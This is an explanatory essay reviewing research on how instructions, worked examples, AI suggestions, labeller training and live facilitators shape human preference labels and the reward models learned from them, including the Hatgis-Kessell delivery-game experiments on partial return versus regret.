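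Instructions often explain what the work is for as well as how to do it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether knowing the purpose is enough to change people's choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers because they seem unfair.

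In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. These participants saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the offer was training AI. They rejected more low offers ($3 or less) than the control group did (p = 0.01), but about as many higher offers.

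Participants training an AI might have rejected unfair offers to protect their own future earnings, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group (p < 0.001). Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no difference in either experiment.

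Participants gave up money, but very little. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or less than one cent on average. The researchers wonder whether people would do the same for larger sums.

The change in behavior can persist after its cause is removed. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments, people who had trained an AI still behaved differently when they played again, even though they were told that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that they had formed a habit.

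It is less clear why people do this. In some experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. The profitable strategy was to accept low offers, which earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they were following a sense of fairness more than working out what the AI would learn. Kool says of the participants in the 2024 work that "they may not really be thinking about the future consequences" (*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Washington University in St. Louis).

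A brief notice may also have no effect. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let people agree to AI training and choose whether to read about how it would use their data. Most agreed without reading, and they behaved much like participants who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that disclosure changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read, and those who care most about fairness may also be the most curious about what happens to their choices.

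This has limited implications for preference labels. Paid labellers usually know that they are helping to train an AI, so any effect of that knowledge is probably already present throughout a lab's dataset. It could matter more when a lab combines their labels with ratings from ordinary chatbot users, who may just be reacting to an answer. The ultimatum game also involves an obvious fairness norm, which is missing when a labeller compares two explanations of how to remove a damaged screw. The game is most similar to prompts where people have firm ideas about how an AI should behave. For example, a labeller might enjoy a rude joke but choose the polite response because it seems better to teach an AI to be polite.

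This wouldn't necessarily make the label worse, because a lab may want to know what people think an AI should do rather than what they would do or enjoy themselves. The experiments show that people can answer these two questions differently, so instructions should make clear which one the lab is asking. But the experiments don't show which way preference labels would move, and they didn't involve comparing AI responses or training a reward model.

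### What people learn from worked examples

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets used to test how well language models understand text. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions.

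In one dataset, which tests whether a model can tell who or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the worked examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions people wrote. In another, which tests common sense about how long events last, all of the worked examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions, although people could equally well ask "for how much time" or "what is the duration".

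These figures alone don't prove that workers copied the examples, because some patterns may be natural ways to ask about the topic. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions for two of the datasets with no examples in the instructions. The most common pattern was much rarer in the new questions. They also note that the most common pattern differed between datasets with similar tasks, and in each case matched that dataset's instructions.

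Labellers can learn more from worked examples than the rule being illustrated, because the responses also differ in other ways. Suppose a lab explains "prefer the accurate response" with three worked pairs, whose responses also differ in features such as length, tone and use of headings. A feature unrelated to accuracy still has a 1 in 4 chance of favouring the winner in all three pairs or the loser in all three. With ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one does this is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If the accurate response had headings in every example, labellers may be tempted to judge by headings despite the written rule, because checking accuracy takes more effort.

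With eight pairs, the same calculation gives about 8%, but it assumes that the other features vary at random. In practice, the same person may write all the examples, and is likely to make the good responses longer and more polished every time. Parmar and colleagues found five datasets in which workers used the pattern even more often than the examples did, and those datasets had relatively many examples. Variety therefore matters more than number, so a lab could include pairs in which the better response is short, plain or a little blunt. Parmar and colleagues also suggest keeping a large pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample, so that no accidental pattern reaches everyone.

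The patterns also affected models trained on the questions. On seven of the datasets, the researchers trained a language model only on questions that contained the pattern. It averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. The gap was much smaller when they trained on all the questions (56.4 to 52.4), and smaller still for a larger model. So a model can learn patterns from the instructions along with the task, but some variety in the training data greatly reduces the effect.

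People who write questions can save effort by reusing an opening, but preference labellers have less to copy because they only choose between two finished responses. Examples may therefore affect preference labels less than Parmar and colleagues found. The effect would also be harder to detect, because a slight preference for responses that resemble the winning examples wouldn't show up in a search for repeated phrases.

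### Suggested answers

A suggested answer guides labellers more directly than a worked example because it applies to the item they are judging. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four policy experts, who assigned topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted, which they could correct. Every interview was labelled once with suggestions and once without, by different experts.

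The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the experts agreed with GPT-4. A kappa of zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 100% means perfect agreement.

| Interview | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.6% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 59.6% | 68.9% |
| Average | 43.9% | 71.5% |

The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats the 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent, although the study had only four experts and four interviews. An increase on all four interviews would happen by chance one time in 16. The increase is probably real, but its size could differ with other people and documents.

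Higher agreement with an AI could reflect bias, or the suggestions may have pointed out topics that the experts would have missed. The study had no independent set of correct labels to settle this. Its earlier stage gives a better reason for concern. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help, and the other two worked without it. The assisted pair mostly edited what the model had given them and ended up with 12 topics, while the unaided pair found 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics were missing from GPT-4's own list, including policing and surveillance, which experts strongly defended. Suggestions may therefore make people less likely to notice what the AI has left out.

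Other experiments used tasks with a right answer, which makes harm easier to identify. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute gave people a simulated medical classification task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In all three experiments, assisted participants made more mistakes than unassisted ones, and they kept repeating the AI's errors after the help ended. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that the task was easy enough to do well without help and that the AI's errors were noticeable. It also reports that warning people about AI errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Explanations can influence people in a similar way to suggestions. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people labelled data together with a language model, and reading the model's explanations sometimes moved their labels towards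 its own. They still wanted the explanations, and one participant said that they helped to improve the rules he or she was writing.

These participants sorted things into categories, so their results may not carry over directly to preference labels. People might resist a suggestion about their own taste more than one about a fact. But many pairs of responses are close, and a suggestion offers an easy way to decide between them.

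A minority of labellers who follow an AI's suggestions could reverse a result. In the earlier example about the damaged screw, 70% of labellers preferred the short answer A to the long list B. Suppose an AI suggests B, and 30% of labellers accept its suggestion without thinking while the others judge as before. A's share falls to 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, and the reward difference drops from 0.85 to −0.04. If the AI usually prefers long lists, the same shift occurs across many pairs, and the reward model learns the AI's preference from what look like human labels.

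Suggestions also make it harder to check the AI. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4's topic labels matched the experts' labels 44.0% of the time when the experts had worked alone and 71.4% of the time when they had seen its suggestions. A lab that tested GPT-4 against the second set of labels would think it much more accurate, although its output would be the same. To measure how well an AI agrees with people, a lab needs labels from people who haven't seen the AI's answers.

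### Whether AI labellers follow written guidelines in the same way

AI labellers respond to guidelines written for people. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) asked models to mark terms such as diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts, first with a short prompt and then with the original human guidelines. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of correct terms a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The guidelines raised GPT-5's score from 0.46 to 0.73 on one dataset, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 on another. Guidelines seem to help most when a project's conventions differ from what the model would do by default.

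The models then revised the guidelines themselves, using a few documents with known answers, and gained another 0.01 to 0.03. A new rule that recovered missed disease names also led GPT-5 to mark some terms it shouldn't have. People can apply a written rule too broadly too, but they can ask whether it covers an unusual case. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, note that AI labellers can't ask for clarification and rely on the text. They recommend long, detailed guidelines for AI labellers and shorter ones for people, who have limited attention. Across six text-classification tasks, guidelines revised over several rounds raised agreement between AI and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 kappa compared with a first draft.

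None of these tasks involved choosing the better of two responses, but labs do use guidelines for that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human labellers. It removed the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about searching the web. It also gave the judges up to eight labelled example pairs, retrieved for each pair they judged. This resembles Parmar and colleagues' recommendation to keep changing the examples people see, although the retrieved examples could still share a surface feature.

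AI and human labellers may differ most where the guidelines leave a choice open. When Buyl and colleagues asked only which response was better, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the human order of principles in Anthropic's data by 35% and 37%, and DeepSeek-V3 by 53%. These three models, all from 2024, had fairly similar priorities, with supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views mostly near the top. If AI labellers all fill a gap in the guidelines in the same way, they shift the labels in a direction the instructions don't specify.

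## Can labellers be trained to judge in a chosen way, and does the learned reward follow?

Instructions and examples mostly tell labellers which qualities to value, but a lab could also teach them how to turn those values into a choice. Two people can agree on what every event in a game is worth and still disagree about a short clip of play, because one counts the points scored during the clip and the other considers the position it leads to. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a lab can move people from one way of judging to the other. They randomly assigned participants to groups and learned a reward from each group's labels, which makes this the most direct experiment so far on whether guidance changes the learned reward. However, the participants judged clips from a simple game, not AI responses.

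Training labellers changed their labels, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The learned reward usually improved too, but its changes didn't always match the changes in the labels, and in one case the training made it worse.

### Partial return and regret

In the game, a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game. Participants watched pairs of clips, most three moves long, and chose the better one.

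One way to judge a clip is by its partial return, which is the sum of the points scored during it. Another is by its regret, which is how many points the van's moves have cost it compared with the best possible play:

regret = value of start − (partial return + value of end)

The value of a position is the highest score the van could still get from there. Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination, so its position is worth 50 − 10 = 40. On path A it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up two coins, which leaves it thirteen moves away. On path B it drives three squares towards the destination and has seven moves left. (Assume that the van can collect each coin only once.)

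| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Value of the end position | 37 | 43 |
| Best possible final score | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Both ways of judging fit into the Bradley–Terry formula, but they lead to opposite labels for the same points. With partial return, the chance of preferring A is σ(−1 + 3) = σ(2), or 88%. With regret, where lower is better, it is σ(0 − 4), or just under 2%.

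A learning algorithm has to assume one of these preference models, and a wrong assumption can distort the reward it learns. Suppose people judge by regret, so 98% of them choose B, but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. It would then infer that path A scored 4 points less than path B. Both paths have three moves, so only the two coins could explain the difference. From this pair alone, the algorithm would value each coin at −2, when it is really worth +1.

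Most research on RLHF assumes that people judge by partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a better description of how people judge. One of its examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because it hasn't lost any points yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

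Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 labels from 50 people who had learned the delivery game but had no training in either way of judging. Regret predicted the labels better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The advantage was modest, as regret typically gave the recorded choice a 57% chance and partial return gave it 54%. They suspected that people could judge in either way, and that training or the labelling interface could influence which one they used.

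### Showing people the numbers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues began with a proof of concept. Participants learned what everything in the game was worth, including brick roads, roadblocks and sheep (hitting a sheep costs 50 points and ends the game). They drove the van around practice maps, then judged 35 to 50 pairs of clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

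During labelling, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers. People shown partial return picked the clip with the higher partial return 75.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% in the control group. People shown regret picked the clip with the lower regret 75.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the control group.

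The researchers used only the labels to estimate how many points each feature of the game was worth. The learned reward was a short list of weights, much simpler than the reward models that labs train on text. They then calculated the best way to drive according to those weights and scored it with the real points. They counted the driving as near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from that of random driving to that of perfect driving. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes, and the guided arms led to near-optimal driving more often than the control arm at almost every size.

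A lab couldn't use this method in practice, because it would need to know the true reward to calculate the numbers on the screen. The comparison is also flawed because the arms had different mixes of pairs. A second round of labelling added pairs in which one clip ended the game early. These made up 46% of the pairs in the partial-return arm and 41% in the regret arm, but only 21% in the control arm. Such pairs make it much easier to learn a reward under partial return, so they could explain part of the improvement.

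### Teaching with practice and feedback

The second experiment taught people to work out the numbers for themselves. Each arm had ten people, who judged 50 pairs each. Every arm judged the same 500 pairs, which removed the problem of different arms judging different clips.

One group of participants learned partial return under the name "score so far". They calculated it for three clips and received feedback on their answers. They judged six practice pairs in their own way, were then told that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far, and went through a detailed example. They judged six more pairs with feedback, then were told what to avoid, such as choosing a path because the van looked likely to score more later. Finally, they judged another six pairs with feedback.

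Labellers in the regret arm followed the same steps, but learned to add the points scored so far to the most points the van could still earn, a total the researchers called the "biggest possible final score". Both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the clip with the higher total was also the one with the lower regret. Labellers in the control arm learned the game but received no training in how to choose.

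Among people trained on partial return, 75.5% of labels matched it, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Training on regret raised the share of labels that matched regret from 68.8% to 75.4%. This increase was smaller because the control group already tended to judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues had found in 2022.

Each arm had ten people, so each person supplied a tenth of its labels. A few unusual people can't explain the effect of partial-return training, because at least five of the ten must have done better than the control average. If only four had, the figure would have risen by at most 18.5 points, even if those four had matched partial return perfectly, and the observed rise was 21.8. For regret training, however, two people with perfect scores could account for nearly all of the increase.

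Regret training may also have made people more careful in general. Their labels fitted partial return better than the control group's did, although they had been told during training not to judge that way. By contrast, the labels of people trained on partial return fitted regret worse than the control group's did, which is strong evidence that they had changed how they judged.

People could follow a standard without fully accepting it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people in the regret arm averaged 6.3 out of 7 and those in the partial-return arm 4.2, but both groups ended up matching their rule about 75% of the time. These results don't settle whether such labels still count as a person's own preferences.

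This experiment gives little support for using practice tests to decide who is ready to label, as labs often do. In the regret arm, scores on the last six practice pairs did not predict how closely people followed regret afterwards (correlation −0.14, p = 0.71). In the partial-return arm, everyone had the same practice score, so no correlation could be calculated. Ten people and six questions are too few to show that practice tests don't work, but passing one is clearly different from applying the rule to the next 50 pairs.

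The two training arms also answered different questions from the control arm during the real labelling. The control arm answered "Which path do you prefer?", while one training arm had to say which path had the higher score so far and the other which had the higher possible final score. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the question. The question reminded the trained labellers of their rule on every screen, and this reminder could have caused much of the effect.

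### Why partial-return training made the reward worse

When the algorithm assumed regret, labels from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels. When it assumed partial return, the trained group's labels matched that assumption much better than the control group's, but the reward learned from them led to near-optimal driving less often.

The likely reason is a weakness in partial return itself. Suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every move, so that each move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two three-move clips would each gain 6 points, so the difference between them, and therefore the label, would stay the same. But the van's best strategy would now be to keep moving and never arrive, because every move earns a point.

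Such a constant is harmless when a reward model compares single responses to a prompt, but in the delivery game it determines whether the van should finish the job. Pairs in which one clip ends early can reveal the constant, because the shorter clip has fewer moves and gains less from the added points. Regret doesn't have this problem, since changing the reward for every move also changes which moves are best.

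In 72 of the 500 pairs, one clip ended early, but the clips mostly came from random moves and apparently included too few useful endings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by adding 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early. They calculated the labels from the true reward instead of asking people. The algorithm that assumed partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often for every arm, which supports their explanation. Knox and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2022. Without a special set of pairs to correct it, the reward they learned under partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

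The regret-trained group's labels worked well even when the algorithm assumed partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reason. When people judge by regret, the algorithm learns how far each move falls short of the best one available, a quantity called the advantage, instead of the points for each move. The best move has an advantage of 0, and every other move has a negative one. A van that always picks the move with the highest advantage will drive perfectly, so the mistaken assumption does little harm.

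This works only if the algorithm learns the advantage accurately. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that errors in the learned advantage could bias the van toward finishing or against it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention the advantage as a possible explanation for their result but do not test that explanation.

If this is correct, training labellers to match the algorithm can remove useful information from their labels. Untrained people consider where a path is heading, so their labels contain some of the information the algorithm needs about finishing. People who learn to count only the score so far no longer provide it. Before training labellers to judge in a particular way, a lab should therefore check that the reward could be recovered from their labels if everyone followed the rule perfectly.

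### Taking the training to a new game

A lab would normally have to train people on examples whose answers it knows, then give them different material to label. The third experiment imitated this by giving participants the same training with the delivery van, then asking them to judge clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. For example, each move took away at least 5 points instead of 1. Each arm again had ten people.

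Partial-return training carried over well, with 86.3% of labels matching partial return compared with 60.0% in the control arm. Regret training made no difference, with 72.6% of labels matching regret compared with 72.9% in the control arm.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the regret group was tired. To calculate regret, participants had to find the best route from the end of each clip, after already learning two games. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves less able to calculate the number their rule used (4.6 against 6.0). The regret group agreed with their rule more than the partial-return group did with theirs, so they probably didn't ignore it out of disagreement.

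The training may also have had little left to change, because the control group already matched regret 73% of the time and regret training had reached only 75% in the original game. The researchers suggest encouraging people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, since untrained people seem to do so naturally.

### Changing only the question

Training takes time, so the fourth experiment changed only the question on the screen. The control arm again answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, another arm answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose the last two wordings by a ranked vote among themselves. Each arm had nine people because they couldn't find a tenth person for the regret arm who passed the comprehension test soon enough to be sure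 the participant pool hadn't changed.

Asking labellers about immediate outcomes raised the share of labels matching partial return from 54.8% to 65.2% (p = 0.016). Asking about decision-making had no clear effect on the share matching regret, which was 68.7% compared with 69.9% in the control arm.

This control arm used the same instructions and the same 500 pairs as the control arm in the first training experiment, but with new people. Labels matched partial return 53.7% of the time in one arm and 54.8% in the other, and matched regret 68.8% and 69.9% of the time. This is some evidence that the averages are fairly stable, even with groups this small.

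Rewording the question produced about half the effect of the full partial-return training. The training may not have caused the other half, because the trained group also saw a much more explicit question about the score so far. Showing that question to an untrained group would have separated the effect of the training from that of the question.

In the last experiment, the researchers added chance to the game by letting the van enter a tunnel and come out of another at random. The quality of a decision therefore no longer always matched its result. Suppose the van's position is worth 40, and a tunnel leads with equal probability to a place worth 48 or a place worth 20. Entering the tunnel is a bad decision with a regret of 6, because the average outcome is worth only 34. But if the van is lucky, it ends up 8 points better off. A preference model called change in expected return includes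 this gain, so it ranks the lucky van above one that drove sensibly.

Ten people answered the control question, ten answered the question about decision-making, and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. Neither new question moved people significantly towards its target. Matches with change in expected return were 69.4% with the third question, compared with 67.8% in the control group, and matches with regret were 61.2% with the decision-making question, compared with 65.9%.

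However, asking people which path they would start with made their labels fit the regret model significantly better (p < 0.01), although the researchers had designed the question for the other model. Perhaps "to start with" made people imagine choosing a route before knowing how the tunnel would turn out. Designers can't tell from a question's wording alone how labellers will interpret it.

### How closely the reward followed the labels

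The table compares each guided arm with its control arm. The last column reflects how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving, which the researchers judged from graphs without running a statistical test.

| What changed | People per arm | Target | Matching labels, control | Matching labels, guided | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
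| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training and question | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training and question | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
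| Question only | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, with chance | 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The reward improved in eight of the ten comparisons, but the improvements weren't closely related to changes in the labels. The reward improved in five of the six comparisons where the labels clearly moved towards the target, and in three of the four where they didn't clearly move. If better-matched labels caused the improvements, we would expect few improvements where the match stayed the same.

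The percentages may miss changes that matter. A reward can depend heavily on a few informative pairs, such as those in which the van reaches its destination, and a group could judge these better without raising its overall score. The differences could also be due to chance. The researchers learned rewards from many random subsets of each arm's labels, but all of an arm's subsets came from the same nine or ten people. Comparing these subsets shows how the result depends on which labels the algorithm uses, but not how it would change with another group of people. The significance tests on the labels have a similar weakness, because their sample size is the number of labels, not the number of people.

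Exclusions add to the uncertainty. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control arm, 9 of 19 from the partial-return arm and 1 of 11 from the regret arm, mostly replacing them until each arm had ten. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the uneven exclusions may have left these groups different by the end. For example, regret training may have helped people pass the comprehension test, while the control arm kept only those who could pass without that help. In the first question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants.

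The results of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) suggest that training can strongly change how people label, and that the labels can then produce a better or a worse reward depending on how the algorithm uses them. The study's conclusion that all of the training led to better rewards overlooks the failure with partial return.

The experiments also gave all participants the same values in advance (1 point for a coin, −50 for a sheep), so the researchers could calculate the correct label for any pair. Labellers who compare AI responses aren't given set values. They may disagree about how much accuracy or friendliness matters, and training them in how to judge could also change how much they value each without anyone noticing.

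### A similar experiment with driving

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with new labellers and the same training. The closest study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), changed what people believed about the AI they were helping to train. Regret compares each move with perfect play, but labellers may not expect the AI to play perfectly. For example, a fast route along a cliff is good for an expert driver but dangerous for one who often makes mistakes.

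The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious car more strongly than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we compare random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash has the more cautious average more often, by 31 percentage points (about 65% to 35% if there are no ties). Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

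This analysis averaged each person's answers, so it doesn't treat every label as independent. But it included only answers given with extremely high confidence, and the video could have affected which answers those were. It's also unclear whether the video changed participants' beliefs about this particular car. Those who saw the crash described the car's skills less favourably, but watching a crash could have made them more cautious about driving in general.

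Dandekar and colleagues didn't train a reward model on these labels, but they studied the effect on learning with simulated labellers, who judged an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent usually scored higher when the labellers were right about how often it moved at random. When it did so 30% of the time, its average score was −3.70 with labellers who assumed the correct rate and −4.07 with labellers who assumed perfect play. At 50%, the scores were −7.36 and −8.45. At 10%, however, the agent did better with labellers who wrongly assumed perfect play, scoring 3.11 compared with 1.47.

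They recommend showing labellers representative examples of how the current AI behaves. These examples are another kind of guidance that a lab would need to control, because labellers who have just seen an assistant make serious mistakes may judge the same risky answer differently from labellers who have seen only its best work.

### Would this work for language models?

Training people to judge by regret instead of partial return would make little difference to most preference labels for language models. These labels usually compare single responses, and Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that for such comparisons the standard training method is the same whether we interpret a response's score as a reward or as an advantage. Either way, the assistant should give the response with the highest score.

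The distinction matters more in longer conversations. Suppose a user reports that a program keeps crashing. Response A suggests a likely fix, and Response B asks for the error message. A is more useful if the conversation ends there, but B may solve the problem sooner if the guess is wrong. Labellers asked "Which response is more useful right now?" would favour A, while those asked "Which response is the better next step?" might favour B. A lab could probably shift labels by choosing between these questions, much as the delivery experiments did, but labellers would have to imagine how the conversation might continue, whereas in those experiments they could use a map to calculate what came next.

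Recent work on this problem has mostly changed the algorithm rather than the labellers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partly finished answer by where they expect it to lead and by the alternatives they can imagine, and proposes a training method based on regret. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model that falls between partial return and regret and assumes that people understand how the agent they are watching behaves but not what optimal behaviour would look like. Researchers therefore still disagree about which preference model describes people best, so a lab that trained its labellers to follow one would risk choosing the wrong one.

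## Does a live facilitator change the labels?

No published study seems to have randomly assigned preference labellers to work with or without a live facilitator and then trained reward models on both sets of labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest with their delivery game, but they taught people through a fixed series of exercises rather than a person who could answer questions. The evidence on live facilitation is therefore indirect and comes mostly from survey interviews and from experiments in which people discuss how to classify a piece of text.

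In those settings, a person who explains terms can change many answers, and people who argue about a hard case can become more accurate. But most studies used questions with a correct answer or an official definition. There is very little evidence on whether a facilitator changes what people prefer.

### What facilitators do

Facilitators usually contact annotators before labeling starts. For *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, one of the researchers briefed the annotators in a video session. The annotators then asked questions and discussed ambiguous cases in a Slack channel, which the researchers say helped to calibrate ratings across people and languages. Each task had only three or four annotators, and most examples received a single rating, so there was usually no second label to compare with the first to check whether a reply in the channel had influenced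 it.

Other teams hold scheduled meetings. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports individual meetings with each annotator after the first five samples, then check-ins twice a week at first and weekly after that. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, everyone had to complete a calibration phase before labelling began. *SafeTutors* (2026) describes a stricter version for judging the safety of AI tutors. After a pilot round of 15 or 30 items, annotators discussed their disagreements as a group, or in a shared document where a moderator replied. Only those who matched at least 80% of the gold labels could continue.

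Labs have a practical reason to stay in contact with labellers, whose choices may not match the researchers'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers on an early language-model project agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later summarisation project gave labellers detailed onboarding, an open channel to the researchers and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement. The projects differed in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the contact.

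Agreement of 77% is a good result if a lab wants labellers to apply its researchers' standard, but a lab that wants to learn what the public likes should worry that it has collected its researchers' opinions instead. Some projects pursue both goals. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* gives the purpose as learning which responses people prefer, but requires labellers to rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, with regular check-ins and feedback sessions over two months.

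### Explaining, hinting and pressing

A facilitator can change a label by explaining the task, by revealing which answer the lab wants, or by making it uncomfortable to disagree. Suppose a labeller is comparing the short answer about the damaged screw with the long list, and asks in a call whether length matters. The facilitator might explain that the user wants as many options as possible, mention that most people chose the list, or ask the labeller to defend the short answer in front of four colleagues who chose the list. Any of these replies may lead the labeller to switch to the list, and the dataset will contain the same record whichever one did.

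*DeliChess* (2026) shows how much annotators change their labels when they can see the wanted answer. Its researchers trained annotators to classify remarks from group conversations about chess puzzles. The 12 people they selected first labelled 34 remarks alone, then revised their labels after seeing a reference set. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, and the share of remarks with all three labels correct rose from 35.3% to 83.8%. The researchers warn that the later scores measure how people respond to the reference and should not be read as independent agreement. Some annotators probably learned the standard and some probably copied it, but the scores look the same either way.

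Pressure is most likely where one person has authority over the others. For *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), five students labelled the same research papers separately each week, then met to discuss their disagreements. The team leader ran the meetings and had the final say when they couldn't agree. This is a sensible way to settle a factual question, such as whether a paper reports its data sources, but if the students were judging which of two jokes is funnier, the final labels could just reflect the leader's sense of humour.

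A live discussion can also affect later labels from people who weren't there. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), group members see one another's judgements, discuss a disputed case live and then write a guideline for similar cases. If one view prevails in the discussion, for whatever reason, it can influence later labels through the guideline.

### What survey interviewers can change

Survey researchers have long argued whether interviewers should help people answer. In a strictly standardised interview, the interviewer reads the question and answers any query with a neutral reply such as "Whatever it means to you". In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same question, then explains its terms in whatever words are needed.

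Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, describe a laboratory experiment they published in 1997, in which people answered questions about fictional characters. Answers were almost perfectly accurate with both interviewing styles when a character's situation clearly fitted the question. When the fit was less clear, such as whether a babysitter who works for several families has more than one job, answers were "almost 60 percent more accurate" in conversational interviews, which took more than three times as long.

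They then tested the two styles on people answering about their own lives. Professional interviewers telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about housing and recent purchases. The first interview was always standardised. The second was conversational for 109 people, chosen at random, and standardised for the other 118. People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interview was conversational, compared with 11.0% when it was standardised. One respondent first said five people lived in the home. When the second interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, the respondent changed the answer to four.

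The changes brought people's answers closer to the official definitions. In the first interview, 57% of the purchases people listed fitted the definition in the question. The share rose to 95% in the conversational interviews and stayed at 57% in the standardised ones. The conversational interviewers also told people in advance that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask questions, so the experiment measures the combined effect of this preparation and the explanations.

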